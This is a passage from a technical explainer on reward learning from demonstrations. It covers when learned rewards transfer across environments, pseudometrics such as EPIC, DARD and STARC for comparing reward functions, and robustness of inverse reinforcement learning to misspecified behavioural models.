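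The agreement would break if s₁ had another action that always earned 0.7 and kept the agent there. In an environment where a₁ always leads back to s₁, a₁ would be the better action under the first function, where it earns 1, but the worse one under the second, where it earns only 0.5. Skalse and Abate leave open exactly which changes preserve the ranking under every τ. They also regard finer partitions as redundant for the methods they study, since demonstrations in one environment can't guarantee the right class even for one other environment.

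### Do simpler rewards transfer?

The examples with changed odds depend on rewards that vary with the next state. If we know that the true reward has the form R(s, a), redistribution is impossible and the problem in the gamble example does not arise. But shaping can still use averages over next states, and those averages depend on τ.

In the drawbridge example, suppose setting off from home earns 0.5 whether or not the bridge is open. Shaping with a potential of −4 in town and 0 at home gives the following rewards.

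| State and action | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Home, stay | 0 | 0 |
| Home, drive | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Town, stay | 2 | 4 |
| Town, drive | 0 | 4 |

With the bridge open half the time and γ = 0.5, settling in town has an expected return of 2 from home under both rewards. If the bridge is open only 10% of the time, the expected return is 1.27 under the true reward but −0.18 under the learned one, so the agent wrongly stays at home. If the potential in town were −300, a drop from 50% to 49% would be enough to cause the same mistake.

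Requiring the reward to depend only on the state reduces the possible error, because shaping must then add the same amount for every action in a state. In the drawbridge example, staying at home always leads home and driving leads to town half the time, so the amounts are equal only if both places have the same potential. Noisy demonstrations that follow a known model therefore determine the reward up to a constant, which doesn't change how policies rank in any environment where journeys never end. But this helps only if the true reward depends on the state alone, and we saw earlier that no such reward ranks policies as the driver's true reward does.

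Skalse and Abate mention an even stronger restriction, to rewards that are nonzero for only one move. No two of these rewards differ by shaping. When outcomes are uncertain, the discount rate can still affect which policies are optimal, although Skalse and Abate say it doesn't under this restriction. For example, a shortcut that reaches the rewarded move four steps sooner but fails half the time is the better route at γ = 0.8, since 0.8⁴ = 0.41 is less than 0.5, but the worse one at γ = 0.9, since 0.9⁴ = 0.66 is more than 0.5.

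Comparisons can avoid the problem without restricting the reward. Skalse and colleagues showed that noisy comparisons of clips leave only the rewards for impossible moves undetermined. In the gamble example, someone with β = 1 has a 73% chance of preferring a clip that reaches x to one that reaches y if the true rewards are 1 and 0, but is almost certain to prefer it if they are 101 and −100. A reward learned this way works for any τ and γ, as long as the new environment doesn't allow moves that used to be impossible. Comparisons of whole journeys also rule out redistribution but leave some shaping undetected, so the guarantee survives a change of τ but not of γ.

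### Demonstrations from several environments

If a person demonstrates in two environments, two reward functions remain indistinguishable only if they predict the same behaviour in both. When the gamble gives x or y at even odds, its value implies that the rewards for x and y average 0.5. When the chance of x is 49%, its value implies that 0.49 times the reward for x plus 0.51 times the reward for y is 0.49. Both equations hold only if the reward for x is 1 and the reward for y is 0.

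Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch showed in 2021 that this approach can also remove the ambiguity due to shaping. They studied rewards of the form R(s, a) and demonstrators who follow the entropy model. Rolland and colleagues (2022) then gave an exact test for two environments with transition functions P⁰ and P¹:

rank [E − γP⁰, E − γP¹] = 2|S| − 1.

Each matrix has a row for every state-action pair and a column for every state, and its columns span the reward changes that shaping can make in that environment. The two sets of changes always share the constants. The condition holds exactly when they share nothing else, and the demonstrations then determine the reward up to a constant.

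Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that learning the reward up to a constant is necessary for transfer to general changes in τ. They also warn that demonstrations may not even determine the reward up to shaping if the demonstrator obeys safety constraints or randomises in a way the entropy model doesn't describe.

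Two environments are rarely enough if rewards depend on the next state. With 10 states and 4 actions, R(s, a) has 40 numbers, and each environment supplies at most 30, so two can suffice. R(s, a, s') has 400 numbers. Shaping hides 10 of them in every environment with the same γ, so learning the other 390 requires at least 13 environments. The remaining ambiguity is harmless under any τ, but not at a different γ.

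### How different must the environments be?

The rank condition assumes that we know the demonstrator's policy exactly. With a finite number of demonstrations, two environments that are too similar are of little use. Suppose we estimate the gamble's value at 49% as 0.50 instead of 0.49. Solving the two equations then gives 0.5 for both x and y, so an error of 0.01 in the estimate causes an error of 0.5 in each reward. If the second environment had a 10% chance of x instead, the same error would give x = 0.9875 and y = 0.0125, which are close to the true rewards.

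*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example where the rank condition holds but the learned reward is the negative of the true one. The demonstrator's actions have almost no effect in either training environment, so the demonstrator behaves almost the same way whether they like or dislike a state. In a new environment where actions matter, the learned reward leads to poor results.

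They therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle θ between the two sets of shaping changes, ignoring the constants that both contain. If the demonstrators in both environments are within ε of optimal under the learned reward, the loss in any new environment is at most proportional to

ε / sin²(θ/2).

Reducing the angle θ from 60° to 6° makes this bound about 91 times larger. In an experiment on a windy grid, the demonstrators faced a north wind in one environment and an east wind in the other. As the wind got stronger, the angle grew and the learned reward worked better in two other environments, one with a south wind and one with no wind but rearranged controls. The bound is often too loose to be useful. For the usual entropy model, it grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), which measures how far ahead the demonstrator looks.

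Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that an agent using a reward learned in a single environment loses little in a sufficiently similar one. This is consistent with the theorems of Skalse and Abate because it relies on a known limit on the size of the rewards. In the gamble example, suppose all rewards are between −1 and 1. Two such rewards that average 0.5 must both be between 0 and 1, so the learned value of the gamble at 49% is between 0.49 and 0.51. The agent will choose the gamble over a sure 0.2. It may still wrongly choose the gamble over a sure 0.495. The learned reward would then be in the wrong OPT class, but the agent would lose only 0.005.

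### Choosing where to ask for demonstrations

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) presents an algorithm that chooses the environments for demonstrations, to reduce the number needed. The algorithm first tries each available environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment that would reveal the most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

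They prove that, after the first phase, the largest loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments there are. In other environments there may be an additional loss, from parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveal. More demonstrations can't reduce this loss, but a better set of environments can. The proofs assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the demonstrator follows the entropy model with a known weight. If the demonstrator departs from that model, the bounds increase in proportion to how suboptimal the demonstrator is.

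In one experiment, each method received 100 demonstrations from randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The table shows the largest loss, multiplied by 100, across 1,000 new environments. In the "evenly different" sets, every pair of training environments was about equally dissimilar, while in the "unevenly different" sets some pairs were much more alike than others.

| Method | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
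|---|---|---|
| Chooses environments from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Tries each in turn, then chooses | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Tries each in turn throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Learns a reward in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copies behaviour from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Learning a reward in only one environment did worse than copying the demonstrator's behaviour there, although the usual argument for learning a reward is that it transfers better than a copied policy.

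In another experiment, the algorithm could choose among 100 mazes. When it chose from the start, 20 demonstrations worked as well as 100 collected by trying each maze in turn. It often picked mazes whose goals were unreachable. In an open maze of this kind, the demonstrator wanders at random, which shows that no reachable square is better than another.

Other researchers have studied what to do when nobody can choose the environments. Villin and colleagues describe work by Hao and colleagues (2026), who derive guarantees for transfer from one environment to a given target when the demonstrations cover the situations that arise in the target. Lazzati and Metelli accept that several rewards will remain possible and look for one that works reasonably well whichever is true.

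## What does a yes-or-no criterion miss that a distance can measure?

A yes-or-no criterion misses the size of the error. If the true reward is (3, 2, 0), then (3, 1.9, 0) and (−3, −2, 0) are both in the wrong ORD class, although the first undervalues action b by only 5% and the second reverses every preference. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a partition doesn't distinguish small errors from large ones, and they repeat much of their analysis with distances between rewards.

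### Every partition separates close neighbours

Every partition with at least two classes has this problem. Suppose rewards R and R' are in different classes, and divide the straight line between them into n equal steps. If both ends of every step shared a class, R and R' would too, because sharing a class is transitive. So at least one step has ends in different classes. Those ends are only 1/n of the original distance apart, and n can be as large as we like. In OPT, for example, (3, 2.999, 0) and (3, 3.001, 0) are in different classes.

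We can't avoid this by putting all rewards within some distance ε of each other in the same class. Being within ε isn't transitive, and a long enough chain of steps of at most ε connects any two rewards, so all rewards would end up in one class.

But we can require the learned reward to be within ε of the true one without dividing the rewards into classes. This requires a suitable distance, and we saw at the start that L2 distance isn't one. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) recommends a pseudometric, which can be zero between two different rewards and so can ignore harmless differences.

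### EPIC and DARD

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposed a pseudometric called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It removes potential shaping from both rewards and then measures how strongly the results correlate.

To compute it, we choose a probability distribution over states and another over actions. Let m(s) be the average reward for a step from s when we draw the action and the next state from these distributions, and let M be the average of m(s) over all states. EPIC replaces R(s, a, s') with

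R(s, a, s') + γm(s') − m(s) − γM.

Shaping with a potential Φ changes the four terms of the adjusted reward by amounts that add up to zero, so two rewards that differ only by shaping become identical after adjustment. The EPIC distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two adjusted rewards over randomly drawn steps. This distance ranges from 0 to 1, and it ignores positive scaling because correlation does.

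In experiments, EPIC gave a distance of 0 between equivalent rewards that two simpler methods treated as different. A learned reward's EPIC distance from the true one also predicted the return of policies trained on the learned reward, even in unseen environments.

Two reward functions that differ only by successor redistribution can have a large EPIC distance. In the drawbridge example, changing the rewards for getting through and being turned back from 1 and 0 to −9 and 10 leaves every policy's expected return the same. But the EPIC distance between the original and changed reward functions is 0.79 (with uniform distributions and a reward of 0 for impossible moves). *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that redistribution alone can produce two rewards with an EPIC distance as close to 1 as we like.

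This is a defect if the learned reward will stay in one environment. But if the odds of crossing the bridge may change, detecting the difference is useful, because the two rewards would then rank policies differently. EPIC doesn't depend on τ, and neither does the bound that *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) derives for it. If the learned reward ranks one policy above another, switching to the higher-ranked policy lowers the true return by at most a constant times L2(R) times the EPIC distance, where R is the true reward and L2(R) is its length.

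This bound can be loose because L2(R) can be very large even when the best and worst policies have similar expected returns. Setting the two bridge rewards to −999 and 1,000 raises L2(R) from about 2 to about 1,400, but leaves the best and worst expected returns from home at 2 and 0. The bound can then allow losses much larger than 2, the most any policy could actually lose.

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, raised a different objection. EPIC averages over steps that may be impossible, such as a jump across town, and a learned reward can be very inaccurate on such steps because it was never trained on them. Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), draws the next states in these averages from τ.

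DARD has no known regret bound, and rewards for impossible steps can still affect it. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues give an example in which the agent goes around a fixed cycle of three states whatever it does. Two reward functions are zero for every possible step and differ only for impossible ones. Every policy therefore gets zero reward under both, but the DARD distance between them is positive.

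### The three steps of STARC

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues designed a family of pseudometrics that ignore exactly the changes that preserve the policy ranking. They call it STARC, for Standardised Reward Comparison. Each member of the family has three steps:

1. **Remove shaping and redistribution.** A linear function replaces each reward with a standard representative of all the rewards that differ from it only by these two changes. One option is the representative with the smallest L2 length.
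2. **Normalise.** Dividing the result by its length removes positive scaling. If the result is zero, it stays zero.
3. **Measure the distance.** Skalse and Abate use half the L2 distance, so that the result lies between 0 and 1.

In the example with one state and three actions, removing shaping just means subtracting the average of the three numbers.

| | (3, 2, 0) | (3, 1.9, 0) | (3, 0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
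| Subtract the average | (1.33, 0.33, −1.67) | (1.37, 0.27, −1.63) | (1.33, −1.67, 0.33) |
| Divide by the length | (0.62, 0.15, −0.77) | (0.64, 0.12, −0.76) | (0.62, −0.77, 0.15) |
| Distance from (3, 2, 0) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.65 |

EPIC gives the same distances here if all actions are equally likely, since there is no next state to redistribute rewards over.

The normalised rewards lie on the circle of ORD classes described earlier, and the distance between two of them is the sine of half the angle between them. Opposite rewards, such as (3, 2, 0) and (−3, −2, 0), are at distance 1, but a chain of 79 steps, each no longer than 0.02, leads from one to the other.

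Under this distance, constant rewards sit at the centre of the circle, exactly 0.5 from every other reward. A partition that only separates them from the rest therefore doesn't separate any close neighbours, which makes it an exception to the argument about borders.

With several states, one way to remove shaping and redistribution is to fix any policy π and replace each reward with the advantage A^π(s, a) under that reward. In the drawbridge example, suppose π chooses both actions equally often. Its expected return is 5/7 from home and 11/7 from town. The standardised reward is then −0.36 for staying home, 0.36 for setting off, 1.21 for staying in town and −1.21 for driving out. Changing the bridge rewards to −9 and 10 leaves these numbers the same, so the STARC distance between the original and changed reward functions is 0.

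### What the distance guarantees

Regret is the true return lost by following a policy when a better one was available. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues use it to define two properties of a good distance d. Let R₁ be the true reward and R₂ the learned one, and let J₁ and J₂ be the expected returns under R₁ and R₂ respectively.

**Soundness** means that a small distance guarantees low regret. For some constant U, whenever the learned reward ranks π' at least as high as π,

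J₁(π) − J₁(π') ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂).

**Completeness** means that a large distance always reflects some serious disagreement. For some positive constant L, every pair of rewards has policies π and π' with J₂(π') ≥ J₂(π) and

J₁(π) − J₁(π') ≥ L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂).

Completeness also requires d to be 0 between any two rewards that each give all policies the same return.

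Every STARC distance has both properties, but EPIC has neither. The next table gives the worst-case regret for several learned rewards when the true reward is (3, 2, 0), as a share of the gap between the best and worst true returns.

| Learned reward | Right ORD class? | Right OPT class? | Distance | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 4, 0) | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0% |
| (3, 1.9, 0) | No | Yes | 0.02 | 3% |
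| (3, 3, 0) | No | No | 0.17 | 33% |
| (3, 1, 0) | No | Yes | 0.19 | 33% |
| (2, 3, 0) | No | No | 0.33 | 56% |
| (3, 0, 2) | No | Yes | 0.65 | 89% |
| (−3, −2, 0) | No | No | 1 | 100% |

For the learned reward (3, 0, 2), the worst case is a switch from choosing a with probability 2/3 and b with probability 1/3 to always choosing c. Both policies earn 2 per step under the learned reward, but the true reward falls from 2.67 to 0.

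The distance and OPT can differ on which error is worse. An agent that optimises (3, 0, 2) perfectly loses nothing, while one that optimises (2, 3, 0) loses a third of the gap, even though (2, 3, 0) is closer to the true reward. STARC distances cover every switch from one policy to another that scores at least as well under the learned reward, including switches made when training stops early. Someone who is sure of finding an optimal policy may prefer a different measure. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues call their definition of regret fairly strong and suggest that a weaker one might allow more permissive distances.

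**A sound and complete distance is zero exactly when two rewards share an ORD class.** If d = 0, then by soundness R₁ ranks π' at least as high as π whenever R₂ does. Distances are symmetric, so R₂ also does so whenever R₁ does, and the two rankings are identical. Conversely, if the rankings are identical, switching to a policy that R₂ ranks at least as high never lowers true return, so d = 0 by completeness.

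Similar reasoning shows that any two sound and complete distances, d and d', agree up to constant factors. Worst-case regret is at least a fixed multiple of d and at most a fixed multiple of d', so d is at most a fixed multiple of d'. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't expect to improve substantially on STARC. But the factors depend on the environment and can be large, so the choice between two STARC distances can still matter in practice.

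### How well the distances predict regret

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues compared 223 ways of measuring the difference between reward functions. They generated random environments with 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95, and calculated how well each measure correlated with regret across 49,152 pairs of reward functions. They calculated regret only for optimal policies.

| Measure | Correlation with regret |
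|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC, using the advantage of a random policy and L2 lengths | 0.856 |
| The same with L1 lengths (sums of absolute values) | 0.873 |

Eight of the ten best measures were STARC distances. With the other two steps unchanged, STARC's method of removing shaping and redistribution beat EPIC's adjustment in 40 of 42 comparisons. The other steps mattered too, since combining EPIC's adjustment with lengths based on the largest entry reduced its correlation to 0.052.

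They also tested a STARC distance in Reacher, a simulated robot arm with continuous states and actions, where they had to estimate the distance from samples. They didn't halve the distance, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

| Reward compared with the true one | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| True reward with random shaping | 0.90 |
| True reward plus a smaller reward for approaching a second target | 1.26 |
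| Random reward | 1.38 |
| True reward with its sign reversed | 1.71 |

The estimated distances are in the order Skalse, Motwani and colleagues expected, but their sizes are far off. The correct distance is 0 in the first row and 2 in the last. The researchers attribute the error to sampling noise and point out that we can still use the estimates to rank rewards. However, we can't use them in the regret bound, because a perfect learned reward would appear to be almost halfway to the opposite of the true one.

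Calculating a distance also requires knowing the true reward. Researchers know it in a test environment they built, but someone learning a reward from real people doesn't.

### What partitions do better

Skalse and Abate adapt their definition of robustness to distances by changing two of its four conditions. A model f is **ε-robust** to a process g if any reward that the algorithm might infer is within ε of the true one, and any two rewards that give the same output under f are within ε of each other. As before, f must differ from g and be able to produce every output of g. If the distance d between two rewards is zero exactly when they are in the same class of P, then 0-robustness is the same as P-robustness.

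Several of the earlier results weaken or fail whenever ε is positive. In one example, four rewards lie in a row, each 1 unit from the next, and a person can behave in three ways, X, Y and Z.

| | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward 3 | Reward 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed model f | Y | X | Z | Z |
| Real process g | X | Y | X | Z |

If an algorithm assumes the model f, the reward it infers is never off by more than 1. When it observes X, for example, it infers reward 2, and the true reward is 1 or 3. If it assumes g, the correct model, it can be off by 2, because it can't distinguish reward 1 from reward 3. So the wrong model gives a better guarantee than the right one, which can't happen with partitions. Robustness is also no longer symmetric, since f is 1-robust to g but g isn't 1-robust to f, even though both produce the same three behaviours.

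If f is ε-robust to g, then any two rewards with the same output under g are within 2ε of each other, because both are within ε of the same third reward and the two errors can add up.

The result that turns tolerated errors into harmless changes of reward weakens in the same way. If f suffices to within ε, and t moves each reward by at most ε, then f is 2ε-robust to f(t(R)), but not always ε-robust. The exact result still holds for models whose ambiguity never exceeds an ORD class, such as the Boltzmann and entropy models. Skalse and Abate could still list every tolerable error for these models, but they describe the list as hard to interpret. For ORD, the matching result was simply that these models tolerate a wrong β or α.

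With a distance, the rule for choosing among rewards that fit the data also matters. Choosing a reward in the middle of the candidates can halve the largest possible error, whereas no such rule can improve the guarantee with a partition.

On the other hand, a distance can show that some reward functions that fail ORD are still close to the true one. We saw that an algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers costs in the ratio 3.1 instead of 3 when the driver is really maximising entropy. This learned reward fails ORD, but its STARC distance from the true one is only about 0.007 (using the advantage of a random policy).

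### Small mistakes about the environment or the discount rate

Skalse and Abate prove that a slightly wrong τ or γ can lead to a reward that is far from the true one, not just in the wrong class. **If a model is insensitive to redistribution and the algorithm assumes even a slightly wrong τ, it can't guarantee an error below 0.5.** The same is true if the model is insensitive to shaping and the algorithm assumes a slightly wrong γ, unless actions have no effect on the next state. These results cover all three standard models.

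The proof combines the 2ε result with a fact used earlier, that either the assumed value of the parameter or the real one must differ from the value that will apply when the agent uses the learned reward. For the value that differs, some reward R† leads to the same behaviour as −R†. The two rewards rank policies in opposite orders where the agent will use them, so the distance between them is 1. If the real value differs, no algorithm can guarantee an error below 1/2. If the assumed value differs, the guarantee is even worse.

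An error of 0.5 is the distance between the true reward and a constant one, so an algorithm that ignored the data and always returned zero would do as well. This limits what an algorithm can guarantee, though its typical error may be smaller. Skalse and Abate point out that for every true reward function, there is a distant one that the data can't rule out. Knowing in advance that all rewards are small can exclude many of these alternatives, as in the earlier gamble example.

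### Small mistakes about behaviour

A behavioural model f might also be slightly wrong about the policy. Suppose that, for every reward, the person's policy is within δ of the one f predicts. Skalse and Abate prove that the learned reward is then guaranteed to be within ε of the true one exactly when f predicts policies more than δ apart for any two rewards more than ε apart. If f predicted policies within δ of each other for two such rewards, a person with one reward could behave exactly as f predicts for the other, and the algorithm would infer the wrong one.

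No continuous model meets this condition for any ε below 1, however small δ is. The proof uses a reward close to zero and its negative. The table below shows the predictions of the Boltzmann model with β = 1 for such a pair, and for another pair that is a problem for a different reason.

| Reward | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.03, 0.02, 0) | 33.8% | 33.4% | 32.8% |
| (−0.03, −0.02, 0) | 32.9% | 33.2% | 33.9% |
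| (30, 20, 0) | 99.995% | 0.005% | almost 0 |
| (30, 0, 20) | 99.995% | almost 0 | 0.005% |

The two small rewards are opposites, at distance 1, but an error of about one percentage point is enough to mistake one for the other. If the true reward is instead (3, 2, 0) and we wrongly move one percentage point from b to c, the learned reward is only about 0.025 from the true one.

Skalse and Abate partly accept the objection that such small rewards are unrealistic because the person would barely care what happens. But they show that requiring every reward to have a certain L2 length doesn't help. Adding a constant to both small rewards gives roughly (10.013, 10.003, 9.983) and (9.987, 9.997, 10.017), which have the same large length and still lead to almost the same behaviour.

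The length of the reward after removing shaping and redistribution measures how strongly the person cares. Limiting this length would help, and the last two rows of the table show that we need an upper limit as well as a lower one. Someone who cares too much almost never makes a mistake, so we learn little about b and c from their behaviour. Under the Boltzmann and entropy models, if the length lies between two known positive limits, a small enough error in the policy causes only a small error in the learned reward, because the policy determines the standardised reward and, between these limits, a small change in the policy can change that reward only slightly.

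In 2023, Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan derived more favourable bounds on the error in the learned reward in terms of the error in the behavioural model. Skalse and Abate object to the use of L2 distance. They also point out that these bounds assume that a single reward fits the data best and often require a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that the fit gets worse at a guaranteed rate as we move away from the best reward. Hong and colleagues don't settle whether this condition usually holds.

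In the three-action example, we can satisfy these assumptions by fixing the reward of c at 0 and putting an upper limit on the strength of preferences, so that the fit is never too flat. But a small L2 error can still be serious when preferences are weak. If the true reward is (3, 2, 0), an L2 error of 0.1 keeps the learned reward within about 0.025 of it in STARC distance, but if the true reward is (0.03, 0.02, 0), the same error could make the learned reward its opposite. The favourable bounds are therefore useful when we know that the person has clear preferences and still makes some mistakes.

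### Finite data

So far we have assumed unlimited data. With a finite sample, we can only estimate the person's policy, and Skalse and Abate note that the resulting error acts like any other small change in the policy.

Suppose a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 and reward (3, 2, 0) makes 1,000 choices. The learned reward, which is the logarithm of the counts, will typically be about 0.016 from the true one. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of choices, so 100,000 choices reduce it to about 0.0016. If the person's reward is (0.03, 0.02, 0) instead, the learned reward needs about six million choices to get within 0.016.

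In both cases the learned reward will almost certainly be in the wrong ORD class. It is in the right one only if the counts happen to fit exactly, as 8, 4 and 1 do, whose logarithms are in the proportion 3 : 2 : 0. This is unlikely with any finite sample, so a real algorithm would nearly always fail the ORD test. A distance allows a more useful statement, such as that the error is below 0.05 with 95% probability.

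OPT is easier to satisfy with finite data. If each state has a single best action, small errors in the learned reward don't change which action that is, so the probability of finding the right OPT class approaches 100% as the sample grows. But if two actions tie under the true reward, small errors nearly always break the tie.

### Low error on the data is not enough

A learned reward can have a tiny average error on a test set and still do severe damage, because it can be inaccurate on the behaviour that training produces.

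For example, suppose the true rewards for actions a, b and c are (3, 2, 0), and c makes up 0.1% of the data. If the learned rewards are (3, 2, 4), their average error on the data is only 0.001 × 4 = 0.004. But an agent that optimises the learned rewards always chooses c and gets a true reward of 0. The STARC distance between the two reward functions is 0.91.

A low enough average error does guarantee that the best action stays the best. An action that makes up a share p of the data can have an error of at most the average error divided by p. If the average error is below 0.0005 here, every entry is within 0.5 of its true value, so a remains the best action. The required accuracy therefore depends on how rare the rarest action is. A language model can give an enormous number of different answers, most of them extremely rare, so the required accuracy is unachievable.

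Another option is to train a policy on the learned reward and measure the policy's return under the true reward. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues object that this takes a lot of computation and doesn't show whether a poor result comes from the reward or from the training. Gleave and colleagues add that a good result doesn't guarantee that the learned reward is accurate.

### Judging by the loss in the intended use

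If we know what the learned reward is for, we can measure the loss in that use directly. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning Problems* (2026) starts from the feasible set, all the rewards that fit the data equally well. It measures how much performance can suffer in the intended application because the algorithm doesn't know which of them is true. It then recommends the answer that does best in the worst case over the set.

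Suppose we know from the data that a is worth 3 and c is worth 0, but we know only that b is worth between 1 and 2.2. We have to decide whether to always choose b or to choose a or c with equal probability. The second option earns 1.5 per step on average.

| Decision | Worst value of b | Largest loss per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose b | 1 | 0.5 |
| Choose a or c at random | 2.2 | 0.7 |

Always choosing b is the safer decision. An algorithm that picked an arbitrary reward from the feasible set might pick (3, 1, 0), which leads to the other decision.

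A partition suited to this use would sort rewards into three classes, depending on whether they favour b, favour the random policy, or rank the two equally. The feasible set includes rewards from all three classes, so by the criterion the data don't suffice. Measuring the loss shows that we can still act while losing at most 0.5 per step.

The paper develops an algorithm, Rob-ReL, for problems where the learned reward is used to assess a preference between two policies, and proves bounds on how much data and computation the algorithm needs. Rob-ReL can work where no algorithm could recover the right equivalence class, but we have to know in advance how the reward will be used, because a decision that is safe for these two policies gives no information about a third.
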